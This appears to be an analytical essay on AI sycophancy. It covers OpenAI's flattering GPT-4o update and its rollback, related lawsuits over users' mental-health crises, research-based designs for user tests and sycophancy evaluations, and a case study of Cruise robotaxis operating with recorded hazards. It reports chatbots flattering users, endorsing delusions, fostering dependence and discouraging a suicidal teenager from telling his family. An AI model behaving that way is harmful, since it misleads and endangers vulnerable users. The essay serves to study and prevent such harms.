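Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting its evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. The lack of a sycophancy test seems at least as serious, because without one the managers had to choose between numbers and impressions. OpenAI's own rules for the model prohibited sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk. It was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made any of that research part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Georgetown Law lists two public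 sets of sycophancy tests that OpenAI could have used, one of them Anthropic's. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had already begun work on such tests, and the main lesson it drew from HH was that it needed them urgently.

A sycophancy test borrowed from existing research might not have caught everything. Much of the research that Georgetown Law summarises examines whether a model agrees with a user's mistaken mathematics or echoes their political opinions, and a model could pass both tests while still praising a plan for a soggy cereal café. But a poor result on even part of the problem would have helped OpenAI identify and measure what made testers uneasy before it decided to launch. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests and allow concerns about behaviour to block a launch.

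### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI told users that the rollback had restored an earlier version with "more balanced" behaviour. That version, known inside the company as GG, had been released in late March. But Altman complained on X that recent updates had left ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI could have gone back further, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. So it replaced a very sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one, which hundreds of millions of people a day continued to use.

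Holding HH back would therefore have done less good than many accounts of the episode imply. If the managers had listened to their testers, users would have avoided about four days of HH but would still have had GG for months. An A/B test could not easily have revealed this wider problem either. It compares a new version with the one in use, which in April was presumably GG, and a fault that both versions share makes little difference to the result.

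OpenAI had an earlier sign that the trouble went beyond one update. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the messages to some senior colleagues and asked them to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said this "got it on our radar". The emails were a warning only to a reader who found the senders' delight with the product alarming, but they reached the company's leaders weeks before the HH decision.

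The emails did not lead to a wider search in time. OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. A sycophancy test might have done more for users than a veto on HH, if OpenAI had also run it on GG and compared both with a fixed standard.

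In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. The non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University compared the two in October and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The switch was unpopular with people who had grown attached to GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the old model in August, then brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

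OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to outside developers (OpenAI, 2026). The company said its newer models offered the warmth and customisation people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not give sycophancy as a reason. On a service with hundreds of millions of daily users, 0.1% could still be several hundred thousand people.

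### Which harms belong to which version

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. The Times does not sort the cases by version, and most people who write about them say only "GPT-4o", a name that covered at least three models. Anyone judging the April decision has to distinguish between those models.

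| Version of GPT-4o | When people used it | What connects it with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Launch version | From May 2024 | Families' lawsuits attack the safety testing before its release |
| GG | Late March to 25 April 2025, and again from 29 April | Adam Raine probably used it in his last weeks. Alice Carrier used it or a later revision |
| HH | 24 to 29 April 2025 | Users reported replies that endorsed delusions and stopping medication |

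Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Writers often discuss his death alongside the sycophantic April update, HH, but he died before it was released. A Lawdragon article (2026), posted on the website of the family's lawyers, places his death a little under three weeks before OpenAI's statement on the rollback. Withholding the April update therefore could not have saved him, though a safer version in March might have.

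Alice Carrier died on 2 July 2025, more than two months after the rollback. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence about the model she used. OpenAI wrote those words about the April update, which it had already withdrawn. The lawyers have a fair point to the extent that the earlier version that the rollback restored had the same fault. Altman's post suggests that it did to some degree, but the quotation does not prove it.

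The warnings in the Slack channel are separate from those alleged in seven lawsuits filed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs allege OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. BABL AI's *Seven Separate Lawsuits Allege ChatGPT Manipulated Users and Contributed to Suicides* (2025) explains that these claims concern the original launch in May 2024. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week to beat Google and ignored its own safety researchers. If they are right, OpenAI discounted two warnings about sycophancy, a year apart and from different people, and evidence for one would not establish the other.

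The plaintiffs' lawyers have little reason to draw these distinctions. In a memorandum filed with the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), they argue that eight of the suits belong together because all of them concern GPT-4o and harm that arose "in or after April 2025". That period includes HH, but also GG, which was in use before and after it. The lawyers blame features that lasted much longer than any one update, such as memory, human-like manners and constant availability, along with heightened sycophancy, so it hardly matters to their theory which version a person used. The version does matter a great deal in judging whether the testers' warning about HH could have prevented a particular injury, and it appears that the warning could not have prevented the deaths of Raine and Carrier.

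It is also hard to show that any version caused a particular crisis. After releasing GPT-5, the safer model, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. With so many vulnerable people using ChatGPT, some would have had crises whatever it told them. A court would have to look at what the chatbot wrote to each person and what that person did next. The chat logs make this easier than it would be for most products.

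State governments have since joined the families. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they ignored internal and external safety warnings. The same month, 42 states demanded records that included information on ChatGPT's sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI replied that it would respond "constructively" and already had measures to protect users (Fortune, 2026). Eight more states sued in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) says those states treat sycophancy as evidence that the company set out to manipulate people and make them dependent.

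The history of HH only partly supports that argument. OpenAI favoured a version that brought people back more often, and it kept GG although Altman considered it too sycophantic. But it withdrew HH, the version that had done best with users in the test, within days of seeing how it behaved in public. A company that wanted flattery for its own sake would have had less reason to do that. OpenAI's explanation, that it misread user feedback, fits the decision on HH better than it fits the months with GG.

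In February 2026 a California judge agreed to coordinate twelve of the private suits, and lawyers filed four more in San Francisco in October. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported on 1 December that the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. The plaintiffs' lawyers expect to question at least 20 OpenAI employees under oath and to collect terabytes of documents. If those documents include the Slack channel posts, they could show what the testers wrote about HH before 24 April and which managers read it.

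## Designing user tests that can show the failure

OpenAI tested HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, on real users before the release, and they liked it. OpenAI later wrote that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show how the model was doing on sycophancy. A user test can miss a fault because it measures the wrong thing, includes too few people, or ends too early. These problems need different remedies. Asking more users whether they liked HH's answers would have made OpenAI more certain that they did, but it would not have revealed the sycophancy.

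### How people rate flattering answers

Evidence that approval ratings reward agreement predates HH. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied data that Anthropic had collected by asking people to pick the better of two answers, with the aim of making its models more helpful. They described each pair by 23 features and calculated which ones predicted the choice. All else being equal, people favoured the answer that matched the user's beliefs.

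When testers choose between two answers, their choice does not show how the chosen answer affects them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments that measured both what people thought of a reply and how it affected them. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had decided that the person was in the wrong, but GPT-4o had disagreed. Participants read a reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own in an eight-round chat with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed either to justify the user's actions or to condemn them. When *Science* published the work, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment, which repeated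 the Reddit one with 801 people and told some of them that a human had written the reply.

| Effect of a flattering reply, compared with a critical one | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, human or AI source | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief of being in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +15% | +9% |

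People who received flattering replies trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. An A/B test that recorded only ratings and return visits would have favoured the flattering version and would not have shown the difference in apologies.

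Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral reply for comparison, so their participants may have disliked criticism more than they enjoyed flattery. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot that presented several views without taking sides. In one of its studies, 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without knowing which was which. Of these, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that its advice was the most useful.

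Ratings can also stay level while a model gets much worse. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini under different instructions, with a simulated user who kept pressing for a wrong answer. The model ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 59.6% with no special instructions, and 8.7% when told to put agreement first. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. They rated the accurate version lowest for respect and satisfaction, and their ratings of the most sycophantic version did not differ significantly from those of the ordinary one.

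With only about 50 people per version, Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest difference. Their instructions also changed the model's tone, so people may have objected to the accurate version's tone rather than its disagreement. Even so, a company that relied on such ratings could have rejected the most accurate version and noticed nothing wrong with the least accurate one.

Two recent papers suggest that people's general preference for agreement is weaker than these experiments imply. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded three large collections of human choices. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in public votes from Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a collection from five countries. The gap was often largest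 when the user was right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared such data with the model answers developers use earlier in training and found that the preference data were not consistently more sycophantic.

The averages hide large differences between topics. When users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the five-country group slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company should break down its A/B results by type of conversation, because thousands of coding questions can obscure the results from a few hundred conversations about marital disputes. If a new version wins easily in personal conversations and nowhere else, someone should read those conversations before the release.

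### Putting harm measures beside preference measures

Besides recording what users think of an answer (a preference measure), a test can record what happens to them (a harm measure). OpenAI had helped to develop some harm measures before it released HH. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned each person to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use that interfered with people's lives.

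Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but the heaviest user averaged nearly 28. Heavier use was associated with worse outcomes even after the researchers accounted for how participants were doing at the start, but participants chose how long to chat, so the trial could not show whether heavier use caused those outcomes. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether changes across the whole sample came from ChatGPT or something else, such as the season.

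An A/B test can show which version does more harm while avoiding both problems, because the company assigns versions at random and tests both groups in the same season. OpenAI could have asked the same questions of people using HH and people using the previous version. The paper describing those questions came out a month before the release.

Ibrahim and colleagues ran something close to that test. For three weeks, 1,364 people either discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. In session after session, people found the flattering version more understanding and helpful than the neutral one. But its users reported being less satisfied with their real-life social contacts, the study's measure of harm, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

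The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had classed that measure as exploratory. They found no significant effect on how much time people spent with others or how well they felt other people understood them. This result would be a good reason to run the test for longer, but not enough on its own to reject a product.

Harm measures can also conflict. In the trial with MIT, personal conversations left people slightly lonelier but less dependent on the chatbot than open-ended conversations did. A company should choose a few main measures before it sees any results. If it checks 20 independent measures at the usual 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one difference where none exists (1 − 0.95²⁰), which gives staff who want to launch good grounds for dismissing a real difference.

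### Running the test for long enough

Web companies have known for years that a change can look good in a short test and bad in a long one. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, studied advertisements on Google's search pages. People who saw poor advertisements gradually learned to ignore all advertisements, which a short test could not detect. Google used the findings to halve the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages.

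A short test can also make a good change look bad. In a 2023 post on *Analytics at Meta*, Facebook's data scientists describe an experiment that sent some users far fewer notifications. Their use of Facebook fell at first and recovered slowly, but after a year they were on the site more than users who received the usual number.

Some of a chatbot's appeal fades with use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to versions of a Meta model every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the versions that behaved like a friend 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the less friendly ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. But people who used the friendlier versions were sadder when conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month.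 A test lasting a few days would have exaggerated the appeal and missed much of the attachment.

Flattery differs from friendliness, however, and its appeal may last. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the flattering chatbot kept its lead in the session ratings, and people felt increasingly understood by it. A company cannot count on users tiring of flattery, so a longer test needs to measure harm as well as collect ratings.

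The company should keep counting people who stop using the product. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026) describes how clicks per active user can rise while total use falls, because the average leaves out everyone who has left. With a chatbot, the missing people could include those who had the worst experiences. The company can avoid this error by comparing everyone it originally assigned to each version, including those who left.

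Few companies will delay every update for two months. An easier option is to launch the update but leave a small random group on the old version for several weeks. Facebook keeps such a group, called a "holdout", away from all the changes it tests so that it can measure their combined effect, as Collis explains in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*. A holdout can reveal a fault that builds up gradually. If each of five updates makes flattering answers two percentage points more common, a company that compares each version only with the one before may approve all five. Comparing its users with a group still on the original version would reveal the full ten-point rise. With a holdout, OpenAI might have learned that GG, the version before HH, was already too sycophantic.

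*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google, after a test of about three months, gives both groups the same version and continues to measure them. Any remaining difference must come from what people experienced earlier. With a chatbot, this would distinguish a version that is just pleasant to use from one that has changed how its users live or whom they turn to for advice.

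*Novelty and Primacy* (2021), which draws on experiments at Microsoft, recommends continuing a comparison until the effect stops changing. A holdout costs money because engineers must keep an old model running, and it delays improvements for the people in it. If the new version proves safer, the company should end the comparison early and move them over. Because a holdout produces results only after most users already have the new version, it suits slow, mild harms better than sudden, severe ones.

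### What a test without faults can rule out

Suppose a company picks a good measure, tests a new chatbot on 3,000 people and finds no serious fault. Under the rule of three, if no fault appears among n independent users, the true rate may still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. In this test, that is about 1 in 1,000 users.

The rule follows from the chance that a test misses a fault entirely. If a fault affects a share p of users, one user avoids it with probability 1 − p, and all n users avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rare fault, this is very close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if the true rate were above 3/n, the test would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time.

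For 3,000 users the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. On a service the size of ChatGPT, which had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, 0.1% is 800,000 people.

| Users tested without a fault | Highest plausible rate | People affected among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 8 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 800,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 80,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 800 |

The last column gives upper limits, not predictions. If a test of 3,000 people finds no cases, there could still be anywhere from zero to several hundred thousand victims. If one case appears, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

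The rule also assumes that staff would notice every fault. If they rely on complaints and only one affected user in ten complains, the limit for 3,000 users rises from 0.1% to 1%. The limit applies only to faults that appear during the test period, and only to the kind of people who took part. After the HH episode, OpenAI said it planned to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch. Volunteers are a good source of complaints, and the users who objected to HH at once were OpenAI's most vocal. But volunteers are not a random sample, so a lack of complaints from them is weak evidence of how common a fault is among everyone else.

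### How many users a comparison needs

The rule of three works for faults that should never happen, such as a chatbot threatening its user. But some people will become psychotic or manic during any test, whatever the chatbot does, so the company has to find out whether the new version makes this more common. That takes far more users.

OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania can serve only as an illustrative base rate. OpenAI based it on signs in conversations after the switch to GPT-5, not on diagnoses, and it does not measure how many of those users ChatGPT had harmed.

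Suppose a new version would double the rate to 0.14%, which on a service with 800 million users means another 560,000 people. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists. With p₁ and p₂ as the two rates, the number of users needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

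The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. With rates of 0.0007 and 0.0014, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0020976 / 0.00000049, or about 33,600 users in each group.

At that size, the company would expect about 24 cases of psychosis with the old version and 47 with the new one. With 10,000 users in each group, it would expect 7 and 14, a gap that could easily be due to chance, and it would detect the doubling only about one time in three. The same test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 50% to 52%.

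The same method gives the numbers for other comparisons, again at 80% power and the 5% level:

| What the company compares | Change it wants to detect | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Average score on a wellbeing questionnaire | 0.2 standard deviations | 390 people |
| Answers that wrongly agree with the user | 10% to 15% | 680 answers |
| Users who approve of the answers | 50% to 52% | 9,800 people |
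| Users with signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% to 0.14% | 33,600 people |
| Users with signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% to 0.077% | 2.35 million people |

Detection errors increase the number of people needed. If the software that searches conversations for signs of psychosis wrongly flags one healthy user in a thousand, the two rates being compared become roughly 0.17% and 0.24%, and each group needs about 65,500 people. Checking for five harms, with a stricter 1% significance level for each to limit chance findings, raises the original 33,600 per group to about 50,000.

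OpenAI had enough users to run such a test, since two groups of 33,600 would have been just over 0.01% of its 500 million weekly users in April 2025. A start-up with 20,000 customers could not run it. The test would also put users at risk, because a new version that doubled the rate would give about 24 more people signs of psychosis or mania. A company should therefore look first for more common warning signs that it can measure without putting anyone at risk. The table shows that these also need far smaller samples.

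### Long conversations and vulnerable users

Bing's chatbot turned hostile and OpenAI's safeguards weakened in very long conversations, which are rare in a random sample. A company should oversample these conversations and report their results separately. The length a test needs depends on the fault. When Naveed and Fain's simulated user argued for wrong answers, most of the model's reversals came in the first few turns, so a short exchange would reveal much of that weakness. Detecting a delusion that grows over several weeks requires a much longer test.

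Testers should also switch on the product's memory, because models behave differently when they know something about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user before each test message, and wrongful agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Without a profile, adding a long earlier conversation about someone's life raised it by about 2 points. An equally long conversation about mathematics and science slightly lowered it, so length alone did not cause the increase.

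A random sample may also include too few vulnerable people to rule out widespread harm among them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. At the lower figure, a test of 3,000 random users would include about 150 of them. Even if none of the 150 came to harm, the rate of harm in that group could still be as high as 2% by the rule of three. On a service with 800 million users, that would be 800,000 people. If all 3,000 participants came from the vulnerable group and none were harmed, the limit would fall to 0.1%, or 40,000 people.

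It would be wrong to recruit people at risk of psychosis to try an untested chatbot without protection. Kirk and colleagues had ethics approval, obtained informed consent and monitored their participants continuously, whereas people in a commercial A/B test may not know they are in one. Companies can begin by testing the model with invented users, whose messages clinicians write or check, and move on to consenting volunteers only if it does well.

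User tests should include ordinary users as well as vulnerable groups, because the milder harms seem to reach nearly everyone, even if the severe ones may fall mostly on a small group. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected people's judgement across a wide range of personalities and attitudes to AI. Ibrahim and colleagues did not find that its effects were concentrated among people with weak social ties.

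### Testing for sycophancy directly

A direct sycophancy test sends a model prompts in which the user clearly wants a certain answer, and counts how often the model gives that answer when it shouldn't. The test can run before the public sees the model. The hard part is deciding when agreement is wrong, because a model should agree with a user who is right.

Testers can send prompts in pairs that differ only in what the user wants to hear. Naveed and Fain ran several published tests of this type on GPT-5.4-mini. In 94.7% of the pairs that showed a difference, the model's feedback was more positive when the user said "I really like" the poem, argument or piece of mathematics. In another test, the model read 1,591 quarrels, once from each side, and in 24.6% of them it told both parties that they were not at fault. The tester does not need to know who was right, because a consistent judge would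 rarely clear both.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead labelled each claim in advance as, for example, false or disputed. Their test contains 3,298 messages from invented users, and a second model grades the answers. On 99 examples it had not seen, the grader agreed with human experts 92.9% of the time. Without a user profile, the 14 models wrongly agreed in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases. They did so more often with users who seemed closed to disagreement (34.2% on average) than with the most open-minded users (14.0%).

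Sycophancy remained common in the models researchers tested in 2026, but the lowest scores suggest that developers can largely avoid at least this form of it. Several Claude models scored close to zero, and the profile raised the rate for Claude 4.6 Opus by only 0.3 points, compared with 21.4 for the older GPT-4o Mini. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already had successors when the study appeared in October, so the figures do not describe the latest products. Because the grader disagrees with experts on about 7% of examples, a difference of one or two points between models means little.

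A user test needs more than one score because sycophancy takes several forms. Naveed and Fain compared a mildly sycophantic version of GPT-5.4-mini with an extreme one. Both validated the user in 94.3% of answers, so they would have scored the same on a test of validation alone. But the mild version found neither side at fault in 40.7% of quarrels, compared with 62.7% for the extreme one, and it kept far more of its correct answers under pressure. A useful test should cover at least praise for the user's work, judgement of the user's conduct, and resistance to pressure on factual answers.

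Companies should also check what their automated graders reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading rules for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers had picked 20 qualities likely to cause this problem, and trained a small Meta model on rules that favoured either each quality or its opposite. Wrongful agreement averaged 39.9% with rules favouring the qualities and 36.9% with rules favouring their opposites. The effect was modest, and the qualities were chosen to produce it, but a company that scores its chatbot for warmth or supportiveness could still be rewarding flattery without knowing it. Someone should read the grading rules and a sample of the highest-scoring answers before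 the company trusts such a score.

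## Operating with a known hazard: Cruise's robotaxis before October 2023

Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors, opened a driverless taxi service in San Francisco in September 2021 and began charging for rides in June 2022. By the summer of 2023, the company was asking California for permission to expand, while its staff had already recorded that the cars had trouble with children and with holes in the road.

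### What Cruise's staff had recorded

In November 2023, about a month after a Cruise car dragged a woman along the street, The Intercept published Sam Biddle's *Cruise Knew Its Self-Driving Cars Had Problems Recognizing Children*. According to the internal safety documents and chat logs it cites, Cruise's software had no precise classifier for small pedestrians, a component that would reliably identify children so that the car could allow for one suddenly running into the road. After one simulation, staff could not rule out that a driverless car would have hit a child. In a test drive, a car's side mirror struck a toddler-sized dummy at 28 mph, although the software had recognised the dummy, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. Staff also noted that the cars did not meet Cruise's goal of being as safe around children as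 an average Uber driver.

Cruise had known for more than a year that its cars also had trouble detecting large holes, including construction pits with workers inside. Staff estimated that, at the fleet's size at the time, one of its cars would drive into an occupied pit about once every four years.

Cruise disputed the article's conclusion. Its spokespeople said that the cars detected children and took appropriate care around them, and that the software had only failed to classify some of them as children. The distinction is fair, because a car that detects a pedestrian of unknown age will still try to avoid that person, though without the extra margin it should leave for someone who may move unpredictably. But Cruise itself said that children needed this special treatment, and the dummy test showed that a car could detect something child-sized and still hit it.

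Cruise admitted that its software had sometimes briefly lost track of children at the roadside in simulations that summer. It said it had fixed the problem and had never seen it on public streets. It estimated the risk of hitting a child at one collision per 300 million miles, said it had since reduced that risk, and pointed out that none of its cars had hit a child on the road. At construction sites, it said, it had improved the detection of traffic cones, kept the cars away from zones with digging, and arranged for remote staff to step in immediately.

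Cruise had also reduced its service during the day, when more children are about, but this may have been partly because of regulators. According to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to scale back after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine in August 2023 and the car's passenger was hurt. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the reduction was a response to the danger to children.

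Cruise argued that its cars had always outperformed a human benchmark and that no vehicle has zero risk. If driverless cars injure fewer people overall, withdrawing them over every recorded weakness could lead to more deaths. But a good average safety record is not enough to decide whether a company should accept a particular hazard, especially one that falls on children and road workers who did not choose to ride in the car. A narrow restriction might also remove most of that hazard while the rest of the service keeps running.

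### Warnings from outside the company

San Francisco's agencies had no access to Cruise's documents, but they were collecting their own reports. The chronology in the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) presentation *Autonomous Vehicle Update* (2023) begins in September 2022, when the city wrote to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, about how Cruise's driverless cars were performing. This was about 13 months before the crash and 11 months before the California Public Utilities Commission voted on Cruise's expansion.

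In December 2022, Cruise asked the commission for permission to charge for rides across the whole city at all hours, starting with 100 cars and adding more as it saw fit. The city objected on 25 January 2023, 28 weeks before the vote, in the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency's *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter* (2023). The public had reported 92 incidents in seven months of 2022 in which driverless cars, mostly Cruise's, stopped unexpectedly and blocked the road. The city proposed letting the fleet grow in steps of 100, 200 and 400 cars, and keeping Cruise out of the downtown core at peak hours until it had gone several months without serious disruption.

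Cruise held that an unplanned stop was an appropriate and safe response. The city replied that stopping to avoid a crash is not safe driving if the car created the risk. Cruise had met city staff about incidents involving the police and fire services, but SFMTA says the company declined to discuss in detail the incidents that affected public transport.

By 31 May, ten weeks before the vote, the city was reporting new kinds of incident. SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution* (2023) reports that driverless cars had entered construction zones, marked with cones and signs, where city employees were working in and under the street. One Cruise car did so at 4:42 a.m. on 22 March. In January, a firefighter had smashed the window of a Cruise car to stop it at the scene of a fire. The filing included 18 written reports from the Fire Department. Three days before the vote, the City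 and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) put the department's total for the year at about 50. Both figures cover all driverless cars, including those of Cruise's competitor Waymo.

The reports from construction zones matter most here because they match a hazard that Cruise itself had recorded. The city knew that cars were driving past the cones but had not seen Cruise's estimate for occupied pits. The commissioners had the city's reports, but if they did not have the estimate either, only Cruise could compare the two.

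The commission approved the expansion by three votes to one on 10 August. Its draft decision had accepted that driverless cars created hazards for firefighters and that its reporting rules might not give it enough information. But it was reviewing whether Cruise's passenger safety plan was complete and reasonable, and it pointed to the DMV's approval of the driving itself. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *San Francisco seeks reprieve from CPUC decision allowing unfettered autonomous vehicle expansion* (2023), the city asked the commission on 16 August to suspend its decision. On 11 September, three weeks before the crash, the city asked it to reconsider. The commission had acted on neither request when the DMV took away Cruise's driverless permits in late October, according to the City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision*.

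A vote against Cruise would probably not have prevented the crash. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023) explains that both companies could already offer free driverless rides at all hours. The car in the October crash was empty. To keep it off the street, the commission or the DMV would have had to withdraw permissions that Cruise already held.

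Pedestrians found it harder than the city did to get a warning to a regulator. To report a dangerous vehicle to NHTSA, a member of the public had to enter its identification number, which is usually printed inside the door frame, where someone whom a driverless taxi has just missed cannot read it. In *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians*, 404 Media reported on emails it had obtained from the weeks after the crash, in which a city official who had met NHTSA staff described the problem. The agency was planning to change the form, and in the meantime suggested using one meant for equipment such as bike racks and windscreen wipers.

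NHTSA found some of its evidence on Reddit. In one video, a Cruise car accelerates into a crosswalk that two women and two children are slowly crossing. The agency opened an investigation on 16 October, two weeks after the crash. Its *ODI Resume* (2023) listed two such videos and two reports of injured pedestrians, and stated that the total number of incidents was unknown. Cruise had called the October crash its first pedestrian injury, but the other injury report has a lower serial number, so Cruise probably filed it earlier.

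### The crash, second by second

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's partly redacted findings with the commission, together with a law firm's report on how the company had dealt with regulators. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, later combined the two reports into a single timeline.

At 9:29 pm on 2 October, a Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car in the lane nearer the kerb. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the street on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. Times in the table are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

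| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The car detects the woman, correctly classifies her as a pedestrian and starts tracking her |
| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk. The car is moving at about 5.5 mph |
| −7.7 | The software predicts that she will cross the car's lane. The car keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane. It has reached about 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic ahead of her |
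| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. The Cruise car is doing 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The software stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The car, at 19.1 mph, begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph. The software records a side impact |
| +0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
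| +1.78 | The car stops |
| +1.83 | It moves off again, with the woman underneath |
| +5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' speeds triggers another stop |
| +8.8 | The car comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too, but that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and looked before driving on. The police found the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault. Stanford CIS (2024) objects to summarizing the crash as "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian", and that summary does leave out the person who caused the crash. But the first collision and the dragging had separate causes, and the Nissan's driver was not responsible for the robotaxi moving again.

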